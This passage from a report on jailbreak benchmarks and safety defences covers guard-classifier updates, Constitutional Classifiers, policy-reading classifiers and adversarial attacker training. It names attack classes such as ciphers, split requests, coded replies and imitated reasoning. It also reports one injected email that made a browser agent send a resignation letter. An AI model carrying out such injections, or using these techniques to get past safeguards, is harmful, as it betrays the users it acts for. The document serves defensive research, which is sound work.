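The four development models were small, but the prompts transferred well to larger and newer ones. All 13 models in a wider comparison, including OpenAI's o1, had attack success rates above 60%, and ten had higher rates than the development models' average. That average was low partly because Llama 2 refuses readily.

The result was very different for a version of Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes the model's internal representations. Only 7.0% of the prompts worked on it. Since it was one of the ten models behind the 81.8% average, the other nine must have averaged:

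(10 × 81.8% − 7.0%) / 9 ≈ 90%

The test therefore clearly separated one well-defended model from the rest, but most of the others scored close together near the top. Two strong models could also be hard to distinguish because both would score near the bottom. If the prompts worked 1% of the time on one and 2% on the other, 500 prompts would yield about 5 and 10 successes, too few to tell the models apart. Zhang and colleagues tested no models released after early 2025. Leading models have since become much harder to break, so it is doubtful that prompts chosen on these four models would still separate newer ones.

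The selection step also removes attacks that would work only on a stronger model. If the development models couldn't read a cipher, none of them would comply with a harmful request written in it, so the request would rank at the bottom and drop out of the test. The final score then wouldn't measure whether a more capable model could read the cipher and comply. Adding stronger development models should help, particularly robust ones, because attacks on robust agents transferred well in the public prompt-injection competition.

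The test contains no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure refusals of harmless prompts.

### Fixed, renewed and private tests

A fixed test lets a developer compare this year's model with last year's on identical prompts, which is also the best way to notice that an old weakness has returned. Replacing the prompts keeps the test difficult, but a change in score may then come from the prompts instead of the model. Suppose last year's model scored 90% on the old test and would score 70% on the new one, where this year's model scores 80%. The new model is ten points better on the same test, but a developer who didn't run both models on the same version would see only a drop from 90% to 80%.

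Results from updated test sets suggest that running a few models on both the old and new versions won't give a simple way to convert scores between them. Naphade and colleagues rewrote the 2024 prompts and added categories, then ran 14 models on both versions with the same judge. The average safety score on English prompts was 0.06 lower on the new version, but the change for individual models ranged from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.20. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions because filters blocked every prompt before it reached them. Among the other 12 models, Kimi K2 fell from second place to seventh.

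Some of the drop probably came from the new prompts being harder, rather than from the original test ageing. Half of the new prompts opened with an appeal to authority, a familiar jailbreak tactic, and some covered new risks. Llama 3 8B lost 0.09, more than the average, and contamination can't explain that loss because Meta had released the model before the original test came out.

Rankings were more stable in Jailbreak Distillation. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their test without any of the original prompts, only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. But both versions used the same attack programs and development models, so a test rebuilt a year later with new programs and models might change the order more.

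Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, which tracks a basket of goods that changes with what people buy. They suggest keeping a stable group of tasks for comparison over time and adding recent ones to reflect current threats. Developers would have to report scores for the two groups separately, since a combined score could change because of either the model or the new tasks.

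Keeping a test private is a separate choice from renewing it. Secrecy makes contamination less likely, but it prevents outsiders from checking the test. Golchin and Wetter could find AdvBench's duplicates and trigger words only because the dataset is public. When a company reports results on its own private jailbreaks, nobody else can see whether the prompts are varied, the judge is reliable, or the company trained on something similar.

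An independent organisation could hold the test instead, but running the test means sending the questions to the developer's model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules required the company to retain the prompts, which would have exposed the private questions. Keeping questions secret also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, a concern the UK AI Security Institute has about its own sabotage tests.

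## Ways of refreshing safety data

A renewed test can reveal a gap in a model's defences, but closing it usually takes new training examples or a change to the system around the model. Developers have several methods, which differ in what triggers an update and who decides what counts as harmful.

| Practice | What starts an update | Source of new examples | Who or what labels them | What the developer retrains |
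|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response | Someone sees a new attack work | A language model writes variants of it | Each variant takes the original's label | Guard classifier |
| Written rules | The developer adds or changes a rule | A language model writes examples for each rule | Each example takes its rule's label | Guard classifier |
| Policy-reading classifier | The developer edits the policy | None needed | The classifier, as it reads each prompt | Nothing |
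| Automated attacker | Each round of training | A model trained to attack | A program or judge model checks whether the attack worked | The target model, and often the attacker |
| Bounties and contests | An outsider reports an attack | People competing for money | A judge model or the developer's staff | Whatever failed |
| Self-labelled retraining | A fixed date | Live traffic | The old detector | The detector |

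Self-labelled retraining needs the least human work, but Piet and colleagues expect it to do badly if an entirely new attack technique appears. Consistency training, which has the model write its own answers, keeps the answers in a dataset current but doesn't supply new attacks.

### From one attack to a thousand

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. A guard classifier, Llama Guard 2, screened each prompt before it reached the chatbot. The chatbots it protected, including GPT-4o, are now obsolete.

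The researchers used six kinds of attack, including ciphers and gradual escalation over a conversation. For each kind, they gave one successful attack to another language model, which summarised the strategy and wrote about 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests. They fine-tuned the guard on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts, then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

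The guard was tested on the same kinds of attack with new harmful requests, and on altered versions of those attacks, such as a cipher that was not in the training data. The attack success rate was the share of attacks that got past the guard and drew a reply that a judge model rated harmful. It fell by 99.6% for the familiar attacks and by 93.6% for the altered ones. About one in 250 of the familiar attacks that used to work still did, compared with one in 16 of the altered ones.

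Most of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. With all the variants, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules to block each attack. These worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on altered ones, as one would expect of rules that match wording.

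The refusal rate on harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped. Some of the variants were faulty. One that should have been a request for a bomb was instead a request for a device to warn a community of emergencies. If a developer labels every variant as harmful, mistakes like this can teach the guard to block innocent requests.

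Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the attack in time. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful reply after sending it. Recognising it then may be soon enough if an attacker needs many replies to do serious damage, but not if the attacker needs only one.

### Rapid response in a commercial product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies a similar idea to live traffic. The Chinese company Sangfor has used it since April 2026 to update a 1.7-billion-parameter guard. Sangfor's security staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums. They also look for harmful topics the guard was never trained on, which customers usually report first.

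To find topics that nobody has reported, the system measures how far each conversation x lies from the guard's training data:

novelty(x) = average over the 10 nearest training examples of (1 − cosine similarity to x)

One method scores each training example against the rest of the training data, then keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. It groups similar conversations and alerts staff when a group reaches 30 conversations. They decide whether the group represents a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask for, or noise.

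Once language models confirm a threat, they write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, they apply the same disguise to harmful and harmless requests so that the guard can't tell them apart by the disguise alone. For a new topic such as gambling, the harmless examples include advice against gambling.

The current guard then classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard gets wrong at least once or classifies with an average confidence of 80% or less, plus some of the easy ones. This matters because a guard can miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. The original guard caught only 43% of harmful gambling prompts and wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts. After the updates for these two threats, it caught 98.9% of harmful gambling prompts with a false positive rate of 1.5%, and 97.7% of harmful role-play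 prompts with a false positive rate of 1.7%. Without the easy gambling examples in the training data, the false positive rate on gambling was 8.8%.

The next table gives the guard's F1 scores on six threats through six updates, one for each threat in the order shown.

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
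| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The guard's performance on earlier threats barely fell as it was updated. Each update trains a new guard from the same base model on all the examples kept so far, and the system doesn't release the new guard if its F1 on any earlier threat has fallen by more than five points. That rule compares each version only with the one before, so small losses could still add up over many updates.

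The updates did much less to prepare the guard for threats it had not yet been trained on. Earlier updates raised F1 on a later threat by at most 11 points, while the update with examples of that threat added between 11 and 74. The guard therefore still needed examples of each new disguise or topic.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. Those hours don't include the time before anyone notices the threat. If noticing takes two weeks, cutting the update from 65 hours to 20 shortens the total delay by only 11%, from 401 hours to 356.

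Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. Ming and colleagues developed the product and drew their main tests from its traffic, but the guard also scored 92% to 97% on attacks they reproduced from three published methods.

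The system was compared with *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guard that retrains itself when prompts look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never updated for either kind of misinformation, because those prompts looked like ordinary text. Its F1 on the territorial misinformation stayed at 18.8%.

Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each threat. Without that check, an attacker could poison the training data with a stream of misleading prompts, for example to make the guard block a competitor's customers or accept a harmful topic as normal.

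### Writing examples from rules

A developer can also write down what it wants to block and generate examples before anyone attacks. Anthropic took this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starting with a list of allowed and forbidden content called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the allowed content includes explaining the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden content includes acquiring restricted ones.

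A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests and replies for each category. Programs then translated and paraphrased them and added known jailbreak techniques. Another program wrote new attacks from descriptions of such techniques. The harmful subjects therefore come from the rules, but many of the ways of disguising them still come from past attacks.

Anthropic trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the chatbot's reply as it appears, so the system can stop a harmful reply midway. It then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work, nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

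That prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use. The researchers trained a second version, which covered chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks therefore tested the prototype, which was stricter than the version with these modest increases. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty participant had found one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

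### The next generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing revealed two types of attack that the first generation of classifiers handled badly. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless. Others got the chatbot to reply in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt.

Anthropic's main remedy was what it calls an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. Anthropic needed no special training examples, since the existing prompt classifier worked well in the new role. More examples of coded replies might not have helped much, because a classifier that sees only the reply lacks the information to decode it.

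The exchange classifier took more compute to run, so the researchers next had a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final version, a probe on the chatbot's activations screens the traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it. The table counts an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

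| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version's single high-risk attack came from about 1,736 hours of red-teaming. If it were no more robust than the first system, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 such attacks, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none:

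(1 + 3.7) × e^(−3.7) ≈ 12%

That result alone is weak evidence of an improvement. Together, the three newer systems had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate, which makes a real improvement more likely. The questions and payments changed between tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

The drop in computing overhead is much clearer, since the final version adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% fall from the 0.38% in the first paper, but the first-generation design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final version refused about a third less than that.

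The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty with no winners therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack by someone with more time or better software.

### Classifiers that read the rules

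Changing the rules for Constitutional Classifiers requires new examples and another round of training. A policy-reading classifier avoids this by taking the rules as part of its input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, which anyone can download. The developer supplies a written policy with each piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks it. If the developer changes the policy, the model uses the new version for its next decision.

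This removes specification staleness from the classifier because there are no old labels to correct. It also suits harms for which a developer has few examples. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the models for such cases if label quality matters more than speed.

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation benchmark and 79.3% on ToxicChat, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 79.8% and 81.0%. On an internal test with several policies at once, the larger model was only 46.3% accurate and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better, especially on complex risks. Editing a policy is quick, but a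 developer still needs labelled examples to check whether the model applies the new wording as intended.

The reasoning also takes time and computing power. Maginative reports that OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning in some recent launches. A service could screen most of its traffic with a classifier that needs little computing power and use a policy-reading one for difficult cases, but it would miss any new attack that the first classifier passed as harmless. A clearer rule also doesn't help if the classifier can't detect a disguised attack.

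### Training an attacker and a defender together

Rules and past attacks both limit the data to what people have already thought of. An attacker that learns during training can go further, because it has to find new attacks as the defender improves. The largest published example is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained a copy of GPT-5.5 to attack, using about as much computing time as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

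In each round, a defending model gets an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. The attacker gets a goal, such as leaking private data, and may change one untrusted item that the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. Programs and judge models reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach.

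The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing to do anything. Reinforcement learning updates both models before the next round.

When trained against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. When trained against many defenders with different weaknesses, the attacker examined each one and chose a suitable attack. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that beat one model often failed on the others. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on separate tests than those trained against a fixed attacker.

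*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) had already found, with smaller models, that training the attacker and defender together improved safety by 17.33% more than training the defender against a fixed attacker. The original model also assigned lower probability to the resulting attacks.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on the scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Part of this advantage came from being able to test and revise attacks. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write one attack without testing it.

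### How far the protection extends

Training on GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 much harder to fool. An early version of GPT-Red had found that text imitating a model's private reasoning could fool GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Such attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's flagship, less than 10% of the time. Sol failed on only 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user. OpenAI also checked that the model hadn't lost general ability or begun to refuse legitimate requests.

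GPT-5.6 resisted a smaller share of attacks in harder tests. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets, and all coding tasks with tools, out of its training and tested it on those. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best one. This is good evidence that the training generalizes, but the failure rates, between 11% and nearly 50%, are far above the 0.05% on ordinary GPT-Red attacks.

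GPT-5.6 Sol also improved more against prompt injections, which GPT-Red had practised more than jailbreaks, images and long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0% of known injections in search results and tool outputs, up from 69.7% for GPT-5.4. On difficult jailbreaks spread over several turns, it did about as well as GPT-5.5.

OpenAI had been running a similar cycle on its Atlas browser agent since 2025. An attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce. In one case, the attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It feeds attacks seen in real use into the same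 process and uses the findings to improve its monitoring and the agent's instructions. OpenAI published no success rates for that update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

### Whether the attacker shares the defender's blind spots

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and practised on related models, so it may overlook the same attacks that those models fail to guard against. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses and its attacker can find 80 of them. If training fixed all 80, the attacker's success rate would fall to zero, but the other 20 weaknesses would remain, and running the same attacker for longer wouldn't reveal them.

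An attacker that shares ancestry with the defender also has advantages. It can predict how related models will interpret a prompt, and the developer can give it access to the defender's private reasoning, which outside attackers usually can't see. OpenAI expects this access to help its attacker find weaknesses before outsiders do.

An attacker that produces a narrow range of attacks is a problem even without common ancestry. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that training attacker and defender together tends to reduce the variety of attacks, which may leave the defender less robust to unfamiliar ones. Training GPT-Red against many defenders made this less likely, but all of them came from OpenAI. GPT-Red succeeded in unfamiliar settings, including an attack on a real vending-machine agent, which shows that its skills apply widely but not which attacks it would never produce.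 To find those, a developer needs attackers with a different background, including people. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that people may find types of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### Bounties and contests

Outsiders can also find faults that are unrelated to training data and that retraining would not fix. One report in Anthropic's first bounty appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 tokens of a reply after the classifier had flagged it.

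The rules of a bounty affect what it finds. Anthropic paid for jailbreaks that worked on a fixed list of weapons questions, so participants had little reason to report faults in other areas. A working jailbreak may also be worth more than the $15,000 payment to someone who plans to use it. Peng and colleagues argue that reports from well-meaning people help most when their methods resemble real attackers' methods, which is hard for a developer to check.

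Stored attacks from a contest soon lose much of their value as a test. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the prompt-injection contest, although the grader wrongly marked one as successful. When OpenAI had GPT-Red write new attacks for the same scenarios, it reported a success rate above zero but below 4%. The scenarios may therefore stay useful longer than the attacks, if new people or programs keep attacking them.

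### Updating and retesting a released model

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and it planned to continue after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, adds a protection and tests again. The system card's summary of this procedure gives no time limit, so users can't tell how long a reported jailbreak might keep working.

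OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but that they can also get in the way of legitimate users. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but it doesn't help a security researcher who needs the strongest model.

OpenAI also tests new models on recent conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow this, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used automatic graders to look for disallowed content. The test predicted that violations of the sexual content policy would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies. The predicted rates typically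 differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2.

Testing a new model on users' past conversations with GPT-5.5 can reveal a change that a set of old jailbreaks would miss. But those users were responding to GPT-5.5, and attackers had not yet had a chance to study the new model, so a developer also needs to attack the new model directly. OpenAI published new jailbreak and prompt-injection sections in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* when it changed the model a month after release.

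Anthropic's latest classifiers need a further check after such a change, because their first stage is a probe fitted to one Claude model. Anthropic may have to refit the probe whenever it replaces that model, even if the attacks haven't changed.
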